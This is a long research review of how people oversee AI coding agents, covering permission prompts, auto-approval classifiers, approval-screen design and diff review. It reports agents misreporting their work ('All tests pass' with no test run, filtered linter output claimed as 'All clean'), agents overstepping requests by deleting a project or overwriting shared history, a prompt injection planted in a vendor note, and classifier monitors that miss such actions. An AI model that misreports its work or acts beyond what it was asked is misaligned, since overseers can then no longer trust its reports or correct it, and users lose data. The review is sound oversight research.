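A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made them less strict by making them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

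Several differences could explain why people in Yan's study stopped so much more than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions proposed in Yan's study were bad, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. Participants had also just answered questions about similar actions, which may have put them on guard. The prompts described familiar consequences in plain language, whereas a developer often has to work out what a shell command will do. But going beyond a request is not always dangerous. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly seems like a lapse of attention.

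### What developers approve at work

In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier report, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the more cautious users may have moved to other modes. Users refuse proposed plans far more often, so a general reluctance to say no does not explain the low refusal rate for single commands.

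Many prompts never appear because users have written rules that prevent them. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow everything that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. It's unclear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost half have given up most of the protection, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users have.

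Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. That overstates how many turned off every check, because it includes people who once stopped the prompts for a test suite. The clearest figure is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. In those sessions, the permission prompt catches essentially no dangerous actions, however carefully the user would have read it.

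OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal Codex users had allowed all commands beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with safety checks turned off.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, from installing software to reading passwords and other secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type without looking closely. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61%, and the difference from other developers was small enough to be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully can therefore still approve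 commands without close scrutiny, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The figures are self-reported estimates from volunteers, who are not a representative sample. Developers who know enough to recognize careless habits may also be more willing to admit to them.

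A more favorable reading of these frequent approvals is that some people may be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. New users of Claude Code let the agent work without any prompts in about 20% of sessions and allow it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching works for mistakes that unfold slowly, but a command that wipes a folder in a second leaves no time to step in.

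The "don't ask again" option treats one approval as evidence of what the user will want in future. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Participants decided case by case, based on the action's risk, its fit with the task and where the agent was running, and they looked less closely when short of time. Someone who approves the same kind of command ten times may be tired of being asked rather than sure about the eleventh.

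### Why people switch the prompts off

Public complaints about damaged files give some idea of how people come to work without prompts. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports about 13 coding agents, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from issue trackers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

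Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval, which developers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, including some of the same 80, a prompt had appeared but did not make the action's effect clear. Users knew that turning prompts off was risky, but did so to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

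Checks that get in the way of legitimate work have the same effect. A sandbox can stop a program's tests from running, so the agent asks to rerun the command outside it. After enough of these requests, people turn the sandbox off. One user of the code editor Cursor disabled its deletion protection for a sensible reason, to let the agent clean up duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

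We can't use the 80 cases to estimate how much more dangerous it is to work without prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without trouble, and people are more likely to publicly report a wiped drive than a bad command they refused. The reports do show a drawback of friction that a test of the prompt alone would miss. If a prompt is annoying enough that a quarter of sessions start without it, a study of people who still see it will overstate how well it protects users as a whole.

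### Harm in sessions that had already raised suspicion

Anthropic's announcement also compares harm in real sessions. From May to June 2026, Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

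Manual approval did not prevent serious harm, but these figures don't establish that auto mode prevents more of it. They are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm. If the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions run longer without a pause, which gives the system more opportunities to flag something. The bias could also run the other way and understate auto mode's advantage.

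Users also chose their own mode in May and June, when auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic was advising them to review high-stakes work themselves. If they followed that advice, manual sessions would have more often involved live systems, where mistakes are more serious. Anthropic hasn't published a fair comparison, which would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

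### Automated screening as the default

In 2026, the makers of the main coding agents began replacing most permission prompts with a second model. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April as an alternative to manual approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

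Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves and stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. The first figure is weak evidence of accuracy because users may approve almost anything. Some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may have been dangerous.

Anthropic went further and made auto mode the default. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, that default has covered terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse such edits later. The classifier checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. Auto mode also ignores any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run any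 code, such as the one for "python *". Switching to auto mode therefore restores a check that the many users with such rules had removed.

The classifier has a quick first pass, which errs towards blocking and would stop 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second pass, which rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic reports that in an early test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, this brought the false-rejection rate down to 0.4%. But the two passes together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues,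 2026) found that an early version missed most unauthorized actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. It also reports that among team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose to adopt it, and keen users probably produce more anyway, so auto mode may have caused only part of the difference. More pull requests also give colleagues more to review. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May still included at least one blocked action, though the company's count doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

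Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves when they affect production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its earlier report, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. Some customers already limit their use of auto mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of it and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

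This advice assumes that people read more carefully when more is at stake. That may be true of the engineer at Gusto, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, for six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers. Reserving prompts for high-stakes changes would make prompts rarer and so slow habituation. It would not be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session.

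## What an approval screen needs to show

Even a user who reads every prompt can approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. That was part of the problem in 31 of the 290 reports of file damage collected by Zhong and colleagues, including one about a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains, and the prompt shows none of it. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex prompt with a dense shell script whose only effect was to replace one word in one file.

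### The same command with different effects

Sometimes a user can't tell from the text of a command whether it is safe to approve. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make". What "clean" deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The approval prompt would look identical in a project where "clean" deletes only the build folder and in one where it deletes the source code and the project's history.

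One solution is to run the assistant's command before approval, with internet access switched off and a snapshot of the project saved. The system records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read and where it tried to connect. An approver then compares those effects with the user's request. If the approver blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot.

The approver in the experiments was a language model. Under the new system, 7.8% of 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The new system blocked only 1.0% of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Approvers that saw only text tended to block both the dangerous command and the matching harmless one. The advantage was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where 6.7% ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8%.

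Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test whether people judge better with the same record. With the internet switched off, a trial run shows that a command tried to send data to another computer, but not what that computer would have done next.

### Four versions of an approval request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the information on the screen affects people's decisions. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the user has to connect the attachment with an earlier step and with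 the original restriction.

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of earlier steps.

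The fourth interface contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of approval. The user's restriction appeared at the top in its original words, followed by the file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval. Text just above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Users could open the log entries behind that statement. The screen left them to decide whether the transfer broke the restriction.

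| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | d′ | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

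The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the first interface to 75.8% with the last, while the false-rejection rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. People became more cautious, but they also got better at telling bad requests from good ones, as measured by d′ (calculated here from the approval rates). They answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly, up from 57.1%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Adding the arguments, the restriction and the log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and reorganizing the same facts cut them by another 8.3. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that reorganization cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. Reorganization probably saved about five seconds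 per decision compared with the log, though the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero. It didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

The fuller screens took more effort. Median decision time doubled between the first interface and the last, and the score on a standard workload questionnaire rose by more than half. Suppose again that 2 requests in 100 are bad and that people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the first screen with the last would stop about 0.6 more bad requests per hundred, but would also reject about six more good ones and add roughly 28 minutes of review. For each additional bad request stopped, people would spend about 45 more minutes on review and reject about nine more good requests. That may be worthwhile before an agent sends out customer data, but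 hardly for every command it runs.

Even this estimate is probably optimistic. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had reason to stay alert, and sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, who may behave differently from people approving actions at work. More information also helps only those who read it, and Anthropic's testers stopped just 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands.

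### When the assistant writes the summary

The screen could be shorter if the assistant's own summary were enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of each action, a color showing whether the action is reversible, and a panel with the agent's reasons. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E on some of Claude Code's permission prompts shows an explanation of the command and its risk. Salerno and colleagues also conclude that prompts should make consequences and reversibility clearer.

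Such a summary can help someone who doesn't know what a shell command means. But an explanation written before the command runs is a prediction, and a model that hasn't read setup.py has no more information about its effects than the user does. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave their automated approver predicted effects, it allowed less harm than with text alone but wrongly blocked no fewer commands. Giving it observed effects reduced both.

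A clearer account of an agent's work can also make people more confident without helping them find more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that operated a web browser to find information and complete tasks. In the first study, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The user believed this, but the cart contained only two.

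The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. The tasks differed between designs, so this is weak evidence about which design is better. It is more informative that people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A list of sensible steps may not show that the agent made a mistake in carrying one out.

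For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions and linked both to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record of steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

People took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But the published averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, only because people no longer rejected any correct answers.

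With the ordinary display, people's average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 when they missed an error and 5.05 when they accepted a correct answer. They were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted, and that doubt could have prompted another look. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so people were about equally sure of wrong and right answers. The study was small, and the intervals are wide. The interval for the increase in confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero, and the interval for time saved includes it.

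The green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence by making the agent's mistakes more convincing. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account without correcting its errors, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark.

### How often agents misreport their work

Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one such claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real sessions. In a separate set of 339 such claims, most overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on the live system, but the health check it relied on was for the previous version.

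Reports also leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions. On average, a message mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a complete list would be as long as the log. Unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log contained no test run. The more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. Someone who had approved that plan could easily conclude that the agent had followed it.

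Both studies drew on the same collection of sessions, which developers had agreed to share. They also examined reports of finished work, so their figures may not apply to the one-line descriptions in permission prompts. But deciding whether to keep an agent's changes is also a form of approval, and people use these reports to make that decision.

### Linking each claim to evidence

Supporters of summaries can reply that every claim in a summary should link to recorded evidence. In the system Hossain and colleagues designed, a separate recorder logs what the agent does, and the statement about the action's consequence comes from that log rather than from the agent's account. The screen is also meant to show where evidence is missing. If the file or recipient changes after the user reviews the action, the system checks it again.

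The same approach could work for claims about finished work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking each claimed result to the action that verified it and marking any claim that no action verified. "All tests pass" would then link to a test run or carry a warning. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "All clean" after running a program that checks code for errors. The agent had filtered the program's output down to a line that showed only that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. A reader who saw that line next to the claim could have noticed that the line didn't rule out errors. Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker that found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. They didn't test whether linked evidence or the checker's alarms improve people's decisions.

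Links alone are unlikely to be enough. The display that raised false confidence already linked its check marks to screenshots and steps, and people still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. The design by Hossain and colleagues instead draws its statements from an independent record and leaves the verdict to the user. These differences may matter, but no study has yet compared the two designs directly.

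People can also look at real evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding faults varied widely. A useful link therefore has to lead to evidence that could have disproved the claim. A passing test of one part of a program, for example, doesn't show that the whole program starts.

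The independent record can also be incomplete. Participants in the approval study saw only correct statements about consequences. In a separate test without participants, the software that would produce those statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. It did worse on violations spread over several steps, detecting 69 of 80 with complete logs and 51 of 80 with partial ones. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should deliberately show people wrong or incomplete summaries. Until someone runs that study, we won't know how often people notice when the approval screen is wrong.

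## What people find when they read a diff

Ordinary software calculates a diff by comparing the old text with the new, so the diff shows every changed line accurately even if the assistant's report misdescribes the work. But users can still miss faults when they read it. In controlled experiments, reviewers have usually missed about half of the planted faults, and often more.

### How software builds a diff

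A diff tool compares two versions of a program by finding the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order. It marks those lines as unchanged, the remaining lines in the old version as deleted, and the remaining lines in the new version as added. Because the tool compares whole lines, changing one character produces both a deleted line and an added line. Moved code appears as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, and the reader has to work out whether it was also edited.

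The software then groups nearby changes into blocks and adds a few unchanged lines around each block for context. Git shows three above and three below by default. The rest of the file stays hidden unless the reader expands the view. An inline view puts deleted lines above their replacements in a single column, while a side-by-side view puts the old version on the left and the new one on the right.

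Suppose a five-line program sends an email after five seconds, so that the user has time to cancel:

```
1  delay = 5000
2  message = read_draft()
3  check_recipient(message)
4  show_cancel_button()
5  send_after_milliseconds(message, delay)
```

An assistant replaces the last line with a newer command that counts in seconds. With three lines of context, the diff looks like this:

```
  message = read_draft()
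  check_recipient(message)
  show_cancel_button()
- send_after_milliseconds(message, delay)
+ send_after_seconds(message, delay)
```

Everything in this view looks reasonable, but line 1 still sets the delay to 5000, so the email now leaves after 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. The assistant should have changed line 1, but it didn't, so the diff hides that line. A careful reader might notice the new unit and think to look up the value of the delay.

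### Tracked changes and "accept all"

Prose needs a finer comparison than a line-by-line diff, because a whole paragraph may be stored as a single line, and correcting one typo would mark all of it as changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an experimental editor that compares words instead. It strikes out deleted words in red and shows new ones in green, in their place in the document. Track Changes in Word produces a similar display by recording each edit as it happens. Both keep the surrounding text in view, which avoids the problem in the email example, at least when the conflicting sentence is nearby, but readers can miss a contradiction ten pages away as easily as a hidden line of code.

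People who get a rewritten draft from a chatbot have to find the differences themselves. Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 professionals, and 17% said they copied the chatbot's version whole. InkSync breaks a rewrite into small edits that the writer can accept or dismiss one at a time. It also has an "Accept All" button for edits that come from a chat request.

Accepting or rejecting edits one at a time gives the writer more control, but it can separate edits that belong together. If the assistant had correctly changed both line 1 and line 5 of the email program, a user who accepted only the change to line 5 would bring back the 83-minute delay. In prose, a writer can accept a plural subject and reject the plural verb. "Accept all" keeps such edits consistent, but it lets the writer approve unread edits with one click. Laban and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, so their experiments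 can't show whether deciding one by one catches more errors.

### Small changes and large ones

People find a much larger share of the faults in a small change than in a large one. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed three changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers. They used a side-by-side view with up to four lines of context, which they could expand. The researchers had planted most of the faults. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, finished all three reviews, in a median time of 84 minutes. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

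| Change | Lines shown | Faults | Share found | Average time | Time per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 59% | 8.5 min | 16 s |
| Large, with much moved code | 490 | 9 | 35% | 23.9 min | 3 s |
| Large, with a new feature | 233 | 10 | 35% | 26.9 min | 7 s |

To rule out the possibility that the small change simply contained easier faults, Baum and colleagues looked at commands that passed two values in the wrong order, a kind of fault that appeared in both a small and a large change. In the small change, 38 of 50 people found it (76%). Of the 25 people who reviewed the 490-line change before the other large one, only 9 found the first of its two swapped pairs (36%). Ten of those 25 found the swap in the small change but missed this one, and nobody found this one after missing the swap in the small change.

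The reason size matters so much is less clear. A large change may overload readers, or they may decide to put in less effort. The time they spent per line fits reduced effort at least as well as overload. However, they always read the small change first, so some of the time they spent on it probably went on getting used to the code.

Baum and colleagues also tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Forty-five participants tried to remember letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores found somewhat more of the faults that require combining separate parts of the code, as in the email example. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. For other faults it was practically zero. Time spent on the review was more strongly correlated with finding the scattered faults (0.44). Designers could ease the demand on memory by putting the two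 relevant lines on the same screen. When Baum and colleagues placed related parts of a change next to each other, the median in one comparison rose from 5.5 to 8.7 faults found per hour, but people's results varied so much that this could be chance.

The 35% catch rate may be too high for ordinary large changes. Another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, and they had done worse on the small one. The code also contained far more faults than usual, which gave reviewers more reason to keep looking. Baum and colleagues told participants to comment even when they were unsure, but did not report false alarms, so we can't calculate d′ from these results.

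Asking the assistant to split a large change into several small ones seems to reduce false rejections without helping reviewers catch more faults. In *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review*, di Biase, Bruntink and van Deursen (2018) tested this with professionals and graduate students. Reviewers of the separated changes reported fewer problems that weren't really there but found no more real faults, perhaps because they still had to read the same amount of code in total. A change that is small because the task was small has a real advantage that splitting a big task may not reproduce.

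### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and readers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects what people find. They gave 106 participants a change across five short files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. For about half the participants, they swapped those two files.

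| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit in a discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule was too large to put down to chance. On average, people had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three in four participants thought the position of the faults had made no difference to them.

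The discount fault also shows that reviewers can miss a mistake even when the information they need is in view. A comment just above the code said that customers at levels 2 to 4 should get a discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. Only 52 of the 106 participants found the mistake, and they were relatively committed reviewers, because Fregnan and colleagues had excluded anyone who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task.

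File position also affects attention in ordinary work. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in later bug fixes, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files listed first, compared with 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. Each additional file in a pull request cut a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%.

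The link between position and later bugs is very weak, with a correlation of 0.02, and the measure of bugs is rough. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as faulty if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose description included a word such as "fix" or "error". More than half of all files met that test, so it probably includes a lot of routine maintenance. By the same measure, pull requests with two or three files did worse than those with about ten. This need not contradict the experiment by Baum and colleagues, because Rahman and colleagues measured how many files later needed a fix, not the share of faults that reviewers caught. Small pull requests may also have done worse because many of them were repairs to files that were already troublesome.

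Changing the order of the files in a diff is easy to try. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test in which 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments, and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention, when a tool ordered the files by similarity instead of by name. More comments don't necessarily mean more faults found, but a tool that shows an assistant's work could at least start with the file where a mistake would do the most damage.

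### Checklists

An experiment reused the three jEdit changes with 67 developers from an outsourcing company in India. They reviewed code without help, with an 18-item checklist, or with a guided version that took them through the same items one section of code at a time. The guided version helped them find more faults in the small change. The plain checklist helped them find more faults, and find them faster, in one of the two large changes.

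These gains were not consistent, and all three groups found few faults. Most of the developers had little or no experience of code review, and 39 of them had already worked more than eight hours that day. The conditions favored the checklists, because the researchers made sure that at least one item related to each planted fault. A team that writes a checklist for an AI assistant doesn't know which mistakes the assistant will make.

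### Polished code with no author to ask

Many developers say that AI-written code is harder to review than a colleague's code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collects blog posts and Reddit threads about code review and uses a language model to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100. It then builds a theory of how AI affects review from these arguments.

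One proposed explanation is surface plausibility, meaning that AI-written code looks clean and follows the usual conventions even when it is wrong. Clumsy code from a person often means the author was confused, so reviewers learn to slow down where code looks odd. A language model can write a wrong calculation as neatly as a correct one. The reviewer then sees nothing odd, reads less closely and misses more. Some developers correct for this by being suspicious from the start. One described treating AI output like code from a junior developer "who's super confident, but only moderately competent".

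Even a reviewer who reads every line may not know what the code is meant to do. A colleague can explain why they wrote code a certain way, but with AI-written code the reviewer often has to guess its purpose before judging whether it works, which takes time and can lead to the wrong answer. In the email example, a delay of 83 minutes is a fault only because the user wanted five seconds. A reviewer who didn't know that could work out the delay from line 1 and still approve the change.

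Both explanations are plausible, but they remain hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues note that their sources overrepresent outspoken early adopters and include companies with products to sell, and that some of the texts may be AI-written. They present the theory for others to test.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

If polish makes people less careful, a label saying that AI wrote the code might make them more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. In two of the files, a label said that an AI tool had written certain passages, but the tool didn't exist and people had written all the code. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

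People looked at labeled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made almost no difference for very short passages. The label did not change how far people's eyes jumped between points. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labeled code without examining it more thoroughly. Many participants believed they had been more thorough.

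Khojah and colleagues did not measure fault detection, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. They planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. The length of eye movements measures thoroughness only indirectly. Someone who stares at a complicated condition for another ten seconds may be working out what it does, and in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, people who took longer found more faults. The extra time could equally reflect unfocused worry, since companies often tell staff to be careful with AI-written code without explaining how.

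The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Some treated it as a description to help them understand the code. Others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. So part of the extra time may have come from having a prompt to read and compare, not from learning that AI wrote the code. A version of the label without the prompt would have separated the two effects. The prompt may well be the more useful part of the label for someone reading code with no stated purpose.

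### Checking facts in an edited email

With prose, the evidence that a draft is wrong is often outside the document. In the first InkSync experiment, 52 people adapted sales emails for an imaginary travel agency. Laban and colleagues later found mistakes in the emails, including a recommendation to visit a zoo that had closed in 2017. Tracked changes would show that recommendation as new text, but not that the zoo had closed. Major errors appeared in 14.8% of the emails that people edited with a conversational assistant, compared with 6% of the others. People worked faster when the assistant's edits went directly into the document instead of staying in a chat window, but their emails weren't clearly better.

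The second experiment measured how many wrong edits people stopped. Thirty-five people edited emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, with suggestions from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The researchers had told the model to put subtle factual errors in every other reply, so about half of its edits were wrong. When people could see each edit but had no other help, they stopped 23.4% of the wrong ones.

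Laban and colleagues then added a warning to every edit that introduced new information, with a button that suggested web searches to check it. The catch rate rose to 43.5%. The model only has to detect that an edit adds information the author didn't write, not whether that information is false, and its classifications matched the researchers' on 97.5% of a sample of 200 edits. With the warnings, people accepted 1.7 wrong edits per email, down from 2.3. That is a drop of about a quarter, though the paper's introduction describes it as 44%.

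Finally, other participants audited some of the finished emails in a view that highlighted all the text from the assistant. With the warnings and the audit together, people stopped or flagged 73% of the wrong edits. That implies the auditors found about half of the errors that the first person had missed. The highlighting may not explain all of this improvement, because the audit also added a second reader.

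Laban and colleagues don't report how many accurate edits people turned down with and without the warnings, so some of the improvement could come from general caution, as with several of the browser warnings. Participants also had good reason to check, since half of the edits were wrong. Each check took an average of 44 seconds. If only 2 in 100 flagged edits were wrong, checking all 100 would take about 73 minutes, or about 37 minutes for each error found, even if the checks caught both errors. That may be reasonable for a contract or a press release, but few people would do it for everyday email.

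### When a diff helps

Readers are most likely to find a mistake in a diff when the change is small, the view includes the unchanged text that the change depends on, and they have something to check it against. The evidence is strongest for small changes. None of these experiments compared a diff with more context to one with less, so the case for showing more context rests mainly on the finding that scattered faults put a greater load on memory. Giving people something to check against helped in two cases. The InkSync searches roughly doubled the catch rate, and approval screens that added the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps helped people judge requests. But half of the reviewers missed the discount fault even though the rule was right above it, so the display has to make the comparison hard to overlook.

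In the email example, a better view would put the user's request for a five-second delay at the top and show line 1 next to line 5, because line 5 uses the value that line 1 sets. Software can find that kind of link.

No layout makes a very large diff quick to read. People spent 16 seconds per line on the small jEdit change. At that rate, the 490-line change would take more than two hours, but they spent an average of 24 minutes on it and found about a third of the faults. For changes of that size, a user who wants to catch most faults needs tests or other checks as well as the diff.

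## Staged commits and review by a second person

A code change usually passes through several stages before it reaches users, and someone can still reverse it at most of them. But few of these stages require anyone to read the change, and a coding agent can now complete most of them by itself.

### From the working copy to the release

An agent first edits the working copy, the project files on the developer's own disk. Git can restore any version it has recorded, but it doesn't record these edits until someone commits them. Until then, the developer has to rely on the editor's undo command or the agent's snapshots.

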